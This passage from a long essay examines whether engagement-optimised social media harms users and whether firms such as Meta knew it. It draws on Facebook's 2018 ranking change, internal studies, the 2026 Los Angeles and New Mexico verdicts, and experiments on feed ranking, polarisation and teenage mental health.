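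To isolate the effect of X's ranking from that of using the platform, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and shifted some political opinions. Wellbeing didn't change significantly with a switch in either direction. The extra engagement evidently didn't come with much greater happiness, although such a small rise in use could have affected wellbeing too slightly to detect.

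### Using a platform you wish didn't exist

In all these experiments, the people who left knew their friends were still there. Leaving on your own means missing jokes, invitations and gossip, so you may want a lot of money to do it even if you'd be happier in a world without the platform.

For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students kept using it. In the 2023 version of the paper, the average user wanted $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But when asked about having the other students at their university deactivate as well, the average user was willing to pay for it, $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram.

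The usual method would count the $59 as a benefit that TikTok gives each user. But that figure compares being on TikTok with being the only one who isn't. The average user in the study was $28 worse off than if nobody on campus used TikTok. The estimates of consumer surplus in the tens or hundreds of billions may have the same problem, because they also depend on what people would need to be paid to leave while everyone else stays.

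Unlike the late-night viewer, a student caught in this trap may have perfect self-control and may be right to open TikTok every day, given that everybody else does. A screen-time limit or a button for retraining the feed wouldn't help. Students are probably more exposed to this kind of pressure than most people, since they live among their friends, many of whom use the same apps. We can't assume that a 50-year-old who follows a gardening group on Facebook also wishes the platform didn't exist.

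## Whether firms know about the harm or intend it

The average student in the TikTok study would have paid to have the whole campus leave TikTok, whether or not anyone at the company knew it. What the company's staff knew matters when critics blame them. A firm that doesn't realise it is making people worse off may only need better information, but another study is unlikely to change a firm that already knows and carries on.

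### Five states of mind

Suppose autoplay on a video app makes some teenagers lose an hour of sleep. The app's managers could be in any of five states of mind about it.

| State of mind | The managers' attitude to the lost sleep | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Aiming at harm | They want teenagers to sleep less | A plan that makes tiredness a goal |
| Foreseeing and accepting it | They know, would prefer to avoid it, and keep autoplay for the revenue | Research they read before deciding to keep it |
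| Indifference | They keep whatever raises viewing time and don't care what it does to sleep | Launch decisions that consider only viewing time |
| Negligence | They haven't noticed, but a reasonably careful firm would have | Obvious checks they skipped |
| Ignorance | They don't know, and reasonable care wouldn't have told them | Careful tests that found nothing |

Some of these attitudes would lead managers to respond differently if an engineer found a way to restore the teenagers' sleep without reducing viewing time. Managers who had reluctantly accepted the harm would welcome the fix, indifferent managers might never implement it, and managers who wanted tired teenagers would refuse it. But real fixes usually reduce viewing time, and then reluctant and indifferent managers may behave the same way.

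Two versions of the displacement claim, that metrics diverge from values and that optimising them makes people worse off, can be true of a firm whose staff are blamelessly ignorant. The claim that firms *know* about the harm requires at least that they foresaw and accepted it, and the claim that they *intend* it requires that they aimed at it. Critics can also blame a firm for indifference, as Zuboff does, or for negligence, without showing that it knew about any particular harm. Critics who prove only negligence overstate their case if they then allege intent. A firm that shows it never meant to hurt anyone may still have known about the harm, or been indifferent or negligent.

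People in the same firm may also know different things. A researcher may know that autoplay makes teenagers sleep less, while the head of the product has never opened the researcher's slides. In that case, "the company knew" is true in a sense, but the accusation would be much more serious if the person who could have switched autoplay off had also seen the slides.

### Manipulation without malice

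Manipulation sounds like something people do on purpose, but the philosopher Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that it requires only a kind of carelessness. On Klenk's definition, one person acts manipulatively towards another if and only if:

1. they use some method to get the other person to do, think or feel something, and
2. they disregard whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

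Klenk gives the example of a meditation app that sends notifications. A designer manipulates users by choosing a notification because it raises engagement, if they would have chosen any other message that did so, even if the meditation does users good. Choosing the same notification because it reminds people why they might want to meditate isn't manipulation. The manipulative designer doesn't have to hide anything or wish anyone ill. On this account, a team that keeps an evening notification only because it won an A/B test is manipulating its users.

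Klenk later dropped the word "careless" because it suggested laziness, whereas many manipulators plan with great care. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) calls the view "indifference" and extends it to software. On this view, YouTube's "watch next" system is manipulative whatever its designers intended, because it doesn't select videos in order to show viewers why they are worth watching. Klenk also discusses Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, who said in 2017 that its creators knew they were exploiting "a vulnerability in human psychology". Klenk thinks that even with this confession, the link between what Parker intended and what Facebook did to any particular user is tenuous, whereas it's easier to establish what the design is for.

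This definition makes manipulation much easier to prove, but it also makes the charge less serious. Most shopkeepers care whether you buy the coat, not whether you understand your reasons for buying it, and parents often steer toddlers without explaining why. Klenk accepts that these cases count as manipulation and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. A critic who adopts the definition therefore needs something more, such as evidence that the notification leaves people worse off, to justify much blame.

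Manipulation in Klenk's sense depends on how a firm chose its design, so nobody can identify it from the product alone. Two apps could send the same notification at the same time of day, one to remind people of their reasons to act and the other to raise an engagement metric.

### Robert Moses's bridges

People can easily misjudge motives when they infer them from designs. In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), the American political theorist Langdon Winner argued that designers can build power relations into physical objects. His best-known example was Robert Moses, who oversaw the building of many of New York's roads, parks and bridges between the 1920s and the 1960s. Winner wrote that Moses made about 200 overpasses on Long Island too low for buses, which would make it hard for poor and Black New Yorkers, who depended on buses, to reach places such as Jones Beach.

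In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, Joerges (1999) traced the story to Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses and found that it rested on two interviews. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer whom Moses had supposedly told to build the bridges low. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a planner who decades later measured a bridge with a yardstick, found a clearance of 11 feet at the kerb and "knew right then" why Moses had done it. Joerges knew of no earlier source.

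The low bridges also had an innocent explanation. Parkways across the United States generally barred buses and lorries, so Moses had little reason to pay for higher ones. Beachgoers without cars could use other roads or the railway, although Moses vetoed a branch line to Jones Beach itself. Joerges wasn't trying to clear Moses's name, and called him an "undemocratic scoundrel".

Newsday's *Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism* reports that in 2017 the Cornell planning historian Thomas Campanella compared bridge clearances on New York's parkways and found that those on Moses's Southern State Parkway were usually at least a foot lower than the others. If the bridges were low only because buses were banned, those on the other parkways should have been equally low. The comparison makes Caro's story more likely but doesn't prove it, because Moses might have wanted to save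 money or liked the look of low arches.

The sociologists Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper replied to Joerges that no one had definitively established Moses's intentions. Joerges answered in *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999) that those intentions had played no significant part in the argument.

A bridge with 11 feet of clearance stops a 12-foot bus whatever the bridge's builder intended. Likewise, an endless feed removes a stopping point whether its designer meant to trap people or save them a click. Koppelman's yardstick measurement established only the bridge's height. To learn about a designer's motive, we need testimony from people who were present, documents from the time, and comparisons with similar designs. Winner himself recognised that obstacles can be unintended, pointing out that buildings and buses had long excluded disabled people more through neglect than through anyone's intention.

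### Facebook's 2018 change

Facebook left much better records than Moses did. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would prioritise "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (Mosseri, 2018) described the aim as more connection and less "consuming media in isolation".

Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for people's wellbeing than interacting with others. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result of changes to its News Feed. By the end of the month, he reported that use had fallen by roughly 50 million hours a day (Huddleston, 2018, *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes*). That is around two minutes for each of Facebook's about 1.4 billion daily users.

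Facebook had a motive for the change besides users' wellbeing. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported on internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. An employee in a training video mentioned the company's "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, then added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. Since both motives favoured the change, we can't tell from the launch alone which mattered more.

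Facebook measured meaningful interaction with a points system:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 or 30 (reports differ) |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Metz explains in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that a comment could count as significant if it had at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment was worth 30 points, so a stranger's five-word insult could earn 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, nine times the basic value of a like.

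Staff built the first version in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much more people would post after getting that feedback. So the weights reflected what would keep people posting as well as what they found meaningful. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society noted that the document Metz described didn't mention asking people about the content of the posts or comments.

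Facebook's spokeswoman replied that the change was based on a lot of research, that the company had tested three strengths of it before launch, and that it wasn't a "sea change". The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* gives some support to her last claim, because it found that Facebook had already begun counting an emoji reaction as five likes in 2017.

Warnings began within months:

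- **Summer 2018.** Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had got worse.
- **Autumn 2018.** Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts and that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".
- **November 2018.** A Facebook researcher found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, and that the problem extended to many other publishers. The researcher wrote that the incentives did not appear to be "aligned with our mission".
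- **April 2019.** Two researchers reported that a Polish political party's social media team put its posts at 80% negative, up from half, and blamed the change.
- **April 2020.** Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, presented Zuckerberg with several fixes. One removed a boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. Facebook was already doing this for posts about health and civic matters, after early tests found that it reduced false content. In her account of the meeting, Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider version, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI was the company's abbreviation for meaningful social interactions.

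The company's state of mind seems to have changed over those two years. In January 2018 it may have made an honest mistake, or a negligent one if a month was too little time to choose weights that would affect two billion people. By the end of the year some of its researchers knew what was going wrong. If Stepanov's memo is accurate, Zuckerberg had heard about the problem and a possible fix by April 2020, and he made the fix conditional on its effect on the metric, which looks a lot like foreseeing a harm and accepting it.

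In Zuckerberg's defence, the metric was supposed to represent something users valued, so he may have thought he was protecting friendships rather than revenue. But his staff had been reporting for well over a year that it rewarded outrage. If he still treated it as a measure of meaningful interaction, this may be a case of value capture.

In October 2021 Mark Zuckerberg gave a different defence in a note to staff. He wrote that the argument that Facebook deliberately pushed content that made people angry for profit was "deeply illogical", because advertisers don't want their adverts next to angry posts (The Independent's *Mark Zuckerberg says ‘many’ of Facebook whistleblower’s claims ‘don’t make any sense’*). He also asked whether a company that put profit before people would have made a change it knew would reduce the time people spent on Facebook. The blog post *Why Mark Zuckerberg doesn’t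 realize Facebook is evil* answers that a company devoted to its algorithm would, because it sees every problem as a flaw that another tweak can fix.

These replies answer the claim that Facebook set out to make people angry, but they are weak against the charge that it kept a harmful side effect after learning about it. Facebook may also have sacrificed less than Zuckerberg implied. Hagey and Horwitz found that time on the platform did fall, but that the change mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Metz cites a 2019 research note according to which the change also raised revenue and the time people spent looking at their feeds.

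Facebook eventually acted on some of the warnings. In September 2020 it announced that the "angry" reaction would have a weight of zero, and in 2021 it expanded tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. The staff who proposed the new weight for "angry" had asked the communications team whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable". Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice-president, said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to deal with this.

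Both sides can cite the change because they focus on different stages of it. Defenders point to the launch, when the company gave up viewing time for a goal that some research supported. Critics point to the next two years, when the company resisted fixes that might have reduced the metric it had just invented.

### What Meta's research found

Other internal studies dealt directly with users' wellbeing. In a 2019 presentation, Instagram researchers wrote that the app made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. When this became public in 2021, the company pointed out that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that on most of the other issues in the survey, more girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Both corrections matter, and the study also relied on girls' own views of what had affected them, which are weaker evidence than an experiment.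 But the results still gave managers reason to think there might be a problem worth investigating.

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned to Instagram as a consultant, worked on surveys of users' bad experiences. In October 2021 he emailed Zuckerberg and other executives about the results. Among users aged 13 to 15, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous week. Béjar told a US Senate committee in 2023 that executives knew the scale of these harms and had not done enough to address them, and that Zuckerberg never replied to him. Meta answered that it had introduced many tools to protect teenagers.

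Part of this dispute was about how to measure harm. Meta's public reports gave a very low estimate of how often people saw posts that broke its rules. Béjar thought the company should track what teenagers said had happened to them, since a message can upset a 14-year-old without breaking any rule. If he was right, executives who relied on the official figures could sincerely believe that Instagram was safe. After his email, however, they could no longer claim they hadn't been told that those figures differed from what teenagers reported.

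A court filing by US school districts, made public in November 2025, described an unpublished 2020 Meta study called Project Mercury. Meta worked with the research firm Nielsen to study the effects of deactivating Facebook. People who deactivated it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the filing, Meta then called off further work and blamed the results on the "existing media narrative" about the company, although some of its staff thought the findings were valid. One employee compared keeping quiet to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes.

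Meta said it had stopped the Mercury study because the method was flawed. It thought people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better after leaving because they expected to. The published deactivation experiments share this weakness. Meta staff helped run the experiment before the 2020 election, which also found gains from leaving, so the company didn't suppress all such evidence. Still, a firm that finds a worrying result with a poor method has a reason to repeat the study with a better one. Whether Mercury counts as concealment depends largely on why Meta didn't publish it, and the filing presents only documents the plaintiffs selected.

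### The Los Angeles trial

In the same week of March 2026, two juries considered what Meta knew. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman called Kaley (K.G.M.) said that using Instagram and YouTube as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap had also been defendants but settled before the trial.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what users post, so Kaley's lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay. They also showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg set goals for increasing the time people spent on the company's apps. He replied that Meta used to have such goals but had changed its approach. In a 2018 presentation about Instagram, staff wrote that to win big with teenagers the company must "bring them in as tweens", although its rules exclude children under 13. Zuckerberg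 said that Kaley's lawyer was mischaracterising the company's discussions about products for younger children.

The emails are strong evidence that Meta aimed to increase the time people spent on its platforms, but they don't establish that it knew the extra time did harm. Zuckerberg's "basic assumption" that people use valuable things more would be an innocent explanation for the same goals. That explanation becomes harder to believe once he has received research pointing the other way, which is why the internal studies matter so much to the plaintiffs.

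Meta argued that Kaley's difficulties came from her troubled home life. One of YouTube's main arguments was that it isn't a social media platform, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The jury found that both companies were negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in causing Kaley harm. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages.

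To award the punitive damages, jurors had to find that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". *Court Denies Motion to Overturn $6 Million Verdict*, by Kaley's lawyers at the Lanier Law Firm, has "and" instead of "or", which makes the finding sound broader. California law defines malice more widely than everyday speech does. It covers both intent to injure someone and despicable conduct with a "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety. A jury can therefore find malice in a company that foresaw a danger and accepted it, without believing that anyone there wanted to hurt a child.

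In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or grant a new trial. She found ample evidence for both the verdict and the punitive damages, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that she also rejected the companies' Section 230 defence, holding that the law doesn't cover their design choices. She noted that the jury was repeatedly told not to consider content. Meta said the plaintiff's theory was an improper way around Section 230 and the First Amendment. Both companies filed notices of appeal in July.

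An appeal court could accept the facts and still reverse the verdict on this legal question. The line between design and content isn't obvious, because autoplay would keep few people watching unless the videos interested them.

### The New Mexico trial

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking New Mexico's consumer protection law. The state had accused Meta of misleading people about the safety of its platforms and of enabling the sexual exploitation of children. The jury agreed that Meta had made false or misleading statements, and found that it had engaged in "unconscionable" practices that took unfair advantage of children's inexperience (Fortune, 2026).

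Quartz reports that jurors counted 37,500 violations of each of two provisions and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation. A juror said the count was an estimate of how many teenagers in the state might have been affected. New Mexico had wanted about $2 billion, based on 208,000 monthly teenage users.

Meta's lawyers argued that the company tells people about the risks and works hard to remove harmful material, though some gets through. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the jury nevertheless found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms. Meta said it would appeal.

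This verdict goes further than the Los Angeles one on what the company knew, but it is less directly about engagement. A firm that knows predators are using its messaging service and tells parents the service is safe has deceived them, whatever metric it uses to rank posts. To link the deception to the displacement claim, critics also have to show that Meta tolerated the danger because it would have lost users or activity by fixing it.

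### One plaintiff and many users

The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming Kaley, not whether Instagram harms teenagers on average. A substantial factor needn't be the only cause or the main one, so jurors could find for her even if they thought her home life had done most of the damage. For the basic claim, they had to think it more likely than not that the negligence had harmed her, and in a Californian civil case only nine of the twelve jurors have to agree.

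A study of average effects and a court verdict can disagree and both be right. Suppose a feature seriously harms one teenager in 1,000 and slightly entertains the other 999. A study of average wellbeing might find a small benefit, while the one teenager would have a strong case in court. Conversely, if a platform made every teenager very slightly sadder, the total harm could be large, but hardly any of them could prove that the platform had affected them personally. Lawyers also have good reasons to bring their strongest cases to trial first, so plaintiffs aren't a random sample of users.

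The verdict is more informative about the companies' conduct. Kaley's medical history is specific to her, but an email that sets a target for time spent concerns everyone who uses the product. Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. The Los Angeles verdict doesn't bind their juries, but many of those juries will probably see some of the same documents. They may reach different conclusions about what Meta knew, and some cases will end before a jury decides, through settlements like the one Meta made with 47 states in August 2026.

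## Whether engagement-based design harms mental health and politics

The verdict for Kaley does not establish how social media apps affect millions of other people. To find out, researchers have to separate the effects of a feed's design from those of its content and its users. Suppose heavy users of X are unusually angry about politics. X's ranking may be showing them infuriating posts, they may have chosen to follow infuriating people, or people who were already angry may use X more. Researchers can measure how much the ranking contributes by changing it for a random group of users. They have run several such experiments on politics but hardly any on teenagers' mental health.

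### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Most of the political experiments measure affective polarisation, which is hostility towards people who support the other party. A common tool is the feeling thermometer, on which people rate their feelings from 0 degrees (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

Around the 2020 US presidential election, academics working with Meta gave a random group of users chronological feeds instead of ranked ones for three months. About 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram took part, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

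Participants who kept Facebook's ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platform than the average American user, while those switched to a chronological feed spent 37% more, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). The switch therefore cut their time on Facebook by about a fifth.

It also changed what they saw. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. But it didn't significantly change people's hostility to the other party, views on issues, knowledge of the news or political participation. Two related experiments, one that hid reshared posts and one that cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third,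 didn't reduce polarisation either.

Three months may be too short to change attitudes that people have held for years. The participants' friends also kept their ranked feeds, so some posts the algorithm promoted could still reach the chronological group through them.

### Did emergency measures distort the results?

During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that these changes altered the feed the experiment used for comparison. In separate data from Meta, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% around that time.

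This matters most for the finding about untrustworthy content. In the original study, the ranked feed had 41% less of it, or 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency measures had removed 24% of what would otherwise have appeared, the usual ranked feed would have had about 78. That would still have been fewer than in the chronological feed, but the difference would have been only about half as large. This calculation is crude because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and their periods only partly overlapped.

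We can't do the same calculation for polarisation. The measures probably made the ranked feed tamer than usual, so the experiment may have understated the benefit of leaving it. But the public doesn't know when most of the measures took effect or what each one did.

According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the editor of Science that Facebook had announced changes publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them widely. Meta said it had been forthcoming. In a later exchange, *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the measures, and that relying on a platform's own classifications makes academics' findings hard to replicate. *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (González-Bailón and Lazer, 2025) rejects the charge that such research gave companies control over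 how variables were coded.

### Feeds with fewer hostile posts

Later researchers avoided depending on the platforms by using browser extensions that reorder a feed before the user sees it. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used this method with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans on X in summer 2024. *Science* published the study in 2025.

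A language model scored political posts on eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperating with the other party, and flagged those that expressed at least four, about one post in ten. For a week, the extension pushed these posts far down the feeds of one group and added about 11 a day to the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party afterwards, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The margins of error are wide, so either effect could be almost nothing or more than 4 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues say these effects match about three years' change in American polarisation, but polarisation has risen so slowly that three years' change is only about 2 degrees. When people answered questions in the feed, those who saw fewer hostile posts were about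 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more were about 5 points angrier. Surveys after the experiment found no significant change in emotions. The participants all had a fair amount of politics in their feeds and used X on a computer, so the effect on a typical user may be smaller.

The study is good evidence that hostile posts make people more hostile, but weaker evidence that ranking for engagement is to blame. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, so an engagement-based algorithm would promote them, but hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate ones. The preprint found that reordering feeds did not significantly change engagement, while The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

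*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025. It used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X. Some promoted compassionate or curious posts, and one added news from varied sources. On average, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees, and an overall index of polarisation fell by only 0.027 standard deviations. The extension couldn't alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so a platform that adopted such a ranking might have a larger effect.

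### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues tested the algorithm that the company actually used. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Among these people, seven weeks on the ranked feed moved several opinions in a conservative direction:

| Opinion | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
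| Criminal investigations of Donald Trump are unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |

Hostility between the parties didn't change. None of these political opinions changed when people already on the ranked feed switched to the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm introduces people to accounts they then follow. Newcomers to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, and they will keep seeing those activists' posts if they switch to the chronological feed. The same could have happened in 2020, when most participants would already have used ranked feeds for years.

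The people who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest, and may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The effects also seemed to come from Republicans and independents. X's algorithm favoured popular posts, which had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. But it may also have reflected other choices by the company or its owner, so we can't attribute the shift to engagement alone.

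### Ranking by engagement alone

William Brady and colleagues got round this problem by building their own algorithms for Bluesky, a smaller network that lets users install custom feeds. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes how they randomly gave 2,000 people an engagement-based feed, a chronological one or a feed that reduced the influence of extreme users. The experiment ran for eight weeks around the 2024 election.

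After the election, the engagement-based feed showed people 57% more political posts than the chronological one. It also showed more moral and emotional content about people's own groups. Its users overestimated how much people in their network disliked the other side, but underestimated how acceptable those people found toxic language, perhaps because they saw so many people objecting to it.

This is the most direct evidence here that ranking by engagement distorts how people see politics. It doesn't show that they became more hostile, and they didn't engage more with the divisive posts. Bluesky's users lean left, and Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes only modest effects on behaviour. Controlled experiments outside Bluesky offer some support. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based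 Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found that combining personalised rankings with a reward for engagement divided audiences further and led people to consume more extreme content.

### Why the political results differ

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Hostility between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranked to chronological | 3 months | No detectable change |
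| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down or added | 1 week | Moved by about 2 degrees |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | Up to 6 months | Gap narrowed by 1.5 degrees |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm on or off | 7 weeks | No detectable change |
| Brady's team on Bluesky | Engagement-based, chronological or less extreme | 8 weeks | People overestimated it under engagement ranking |

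Part of the explanation is that a chronological feed changes several kinds of post at once. In 2020 it showed people fewer uncivil posts but more untrustworthy ones, and the two effects may have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues removed about 91% of people's exposure to just one kind of post, chosen because it was likely to polarise them, and asked about their feelings within a day.

The researchers also measured different outcomes. Seven weeks may be enough to change someone's view of a news story but not their feelings about a party they have opposed for 20 years. An effect as small as the one Stray and colleagues found could easily have gone undetected in a smaller experiment.

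None of these experiments measures what happens when everybody's feed changes at once. Politicians and publishers adapt their posts to the ranking algorithm, as the Polish party did when it made its Facebook posts more negative after 2018. Someone who switches to a chronological feed still lives in a country whose politicians write for the ranked feed. If this effect is large, experiments on individuals will miss much of the harm.

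### The dispute over young people

The best-known argument that social media harms young people is *The Anxious Generation* (2024) by Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University. Haidt argues that smartphones and social media transformed childhood between about 2010 and 2015 and became a major cause of the rise in teenage depression. He attributes the harm to lost sleep, less time with friends, fragmented attention and addiction. In a large US government survey, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 who had suffered major depression in the past year rose from about 12% in 2011 to 29% in 2021.

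Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed the book in Nature and said science didn't support its central claim. She said hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and mostly found small effects, mixed effects or none. When they did find links over time, they often found that young people who already had mental health problems used social media more, or used it differently.

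Much of the argument is about the size of the correlation. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 British and American teenagers and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge objected that the analysis combined television with social media and boys with girls. For girls' social media use alone, they found correlations of roughly 0.15 to 0.2, which would explain about 2% to 4% of the variation.

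We can't infer causation from either figure. Studies that follow the same children over time provide slightly better evidence, but their results conflict. In 2022 Orben, Przybylski and colleagues found that heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later among girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15. But University of Manchester researchers, who followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years, reported in early 2026 that heavier use didn't predict later anxiety or depression.

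Trials could give clearer answers, but most have been short and have tested adults or university students. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments in 2024 and found an average effect close to zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that Ferguson had mixed one-day breaks with breaks of several weeks, and that people tend to feel better after the longer ones. Their objection is reasonable, since the results of a short break may mostly reflect how much people miss their phones. The large deactivation experiments, which lasted weeks, found small gains.

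Haidt also replies that social media changes life even for teenagers who don't use it. A girl who deletes Instagram can't meet her friends in the park if they are all at home on Instagram. Studies that compare her with heavier users, or pay her alone to quit, would miss this effect. Orben is helping to lead a trial in Bradford, England, that limits social media for whole school year groups of 12- to 15-year-olds, so that friends cut down together. Its first results are due in 2027.

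### Small averages and serious harm

Suppose social media worsens teenagers' mental health by 0.1 standard deviations on average, roughly the effect size in several of the studies that found one. Every teenager could get slightly worse, which would raise a depression rate of 10% to almost 12%. Alternatively, 5% of teenagers could get worse by two standard deviations each, with no change in the rest. Changing the product for everyone makes sense in the first case, but finding and protecting the vulnerable 5% may do more good in the second.

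There are probably some of each, plus teenagers who benefit. When Ine Beyens and colleagues in the Netherlands repeatedly asked 63 teenagers how they felt after browsing social media, 46% tended to feel better, 10% tended to feel worse and the others showed little change. The study was small and measured passing moods, but an average would have hidden the teenagers who tended to feel worse.

An average effect of 0.1 would be far too small to explain the whole rise in girls' depression. If every girl's mental health had worsened by that much, the rate would have risen from 12% to about 14%. A rise to 29% would take a shift of around 0.6. Haidt therefore needs the effects on whole groups of friends to be several times larger than the effects on individuals, which is possible, but nobody has shown it. His critics can't treat a rise of two percentage points as trivial, because it would mean hundreds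 of thousands of extra cases in a country the size of the United States.

### Is the design to blame for poor mental health?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the effects of using social media rather than of optimising it for engagement. In one of the stronger studies, which finds harm even without a ranked feed, the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. They estimated that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, probably by encouraging them to compare themselves with others. Facebook didn't introduce its News Feed until September 2006. If the estimate is right, abandoning engagement-based ranking could still leave part of the problem in place.

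Experiments that changed the ranking itself have found little effect on wellbeing. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect from X's algorithm, and Stray and colleagues found none from the five alternative rankings they tested. Both studied adults, who may be less vulnerable than 12-year-olds.

Ranking is only one part of engagement-based design. Autoplay, notifications and streaks could harm teenagers by keeping them awake, whatever order the posts come in. A researcher could test this by switching off autoplay and late notifications for half the teenagers in a study and tracking both groups' sleep and mood for a year. Platforms could run such a trial far more easily than anyone else. Until somebody does, the claim that these features damage young people's mental health will rest largely on plausible mechanisms and what firms' own researchers have written.

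### Addiction, habit and the few who can't stop

In Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), the technology writer Mike Masnick quotes Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, on whether heavy social media use can be an addiction. Some researchers think it can, because compulsive users lose control, suffer something like withdrawal and carry on despite harm. Others answer that the evidence of neurological dependence is weak and relies on self-reports, and that many heavy users have no serious impairment unless they already had other problems.

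Nesi thinks that a small number of people can't stop even though their use badly damages their lives, and that for them "maybe addiction is the right word". Nesi thinks the word is wrong for the vast majority, including most children, and argues that using it narrowly strengthens the case against platforms, because calling every user an addict shifts attention from product design to individual diagnosis.

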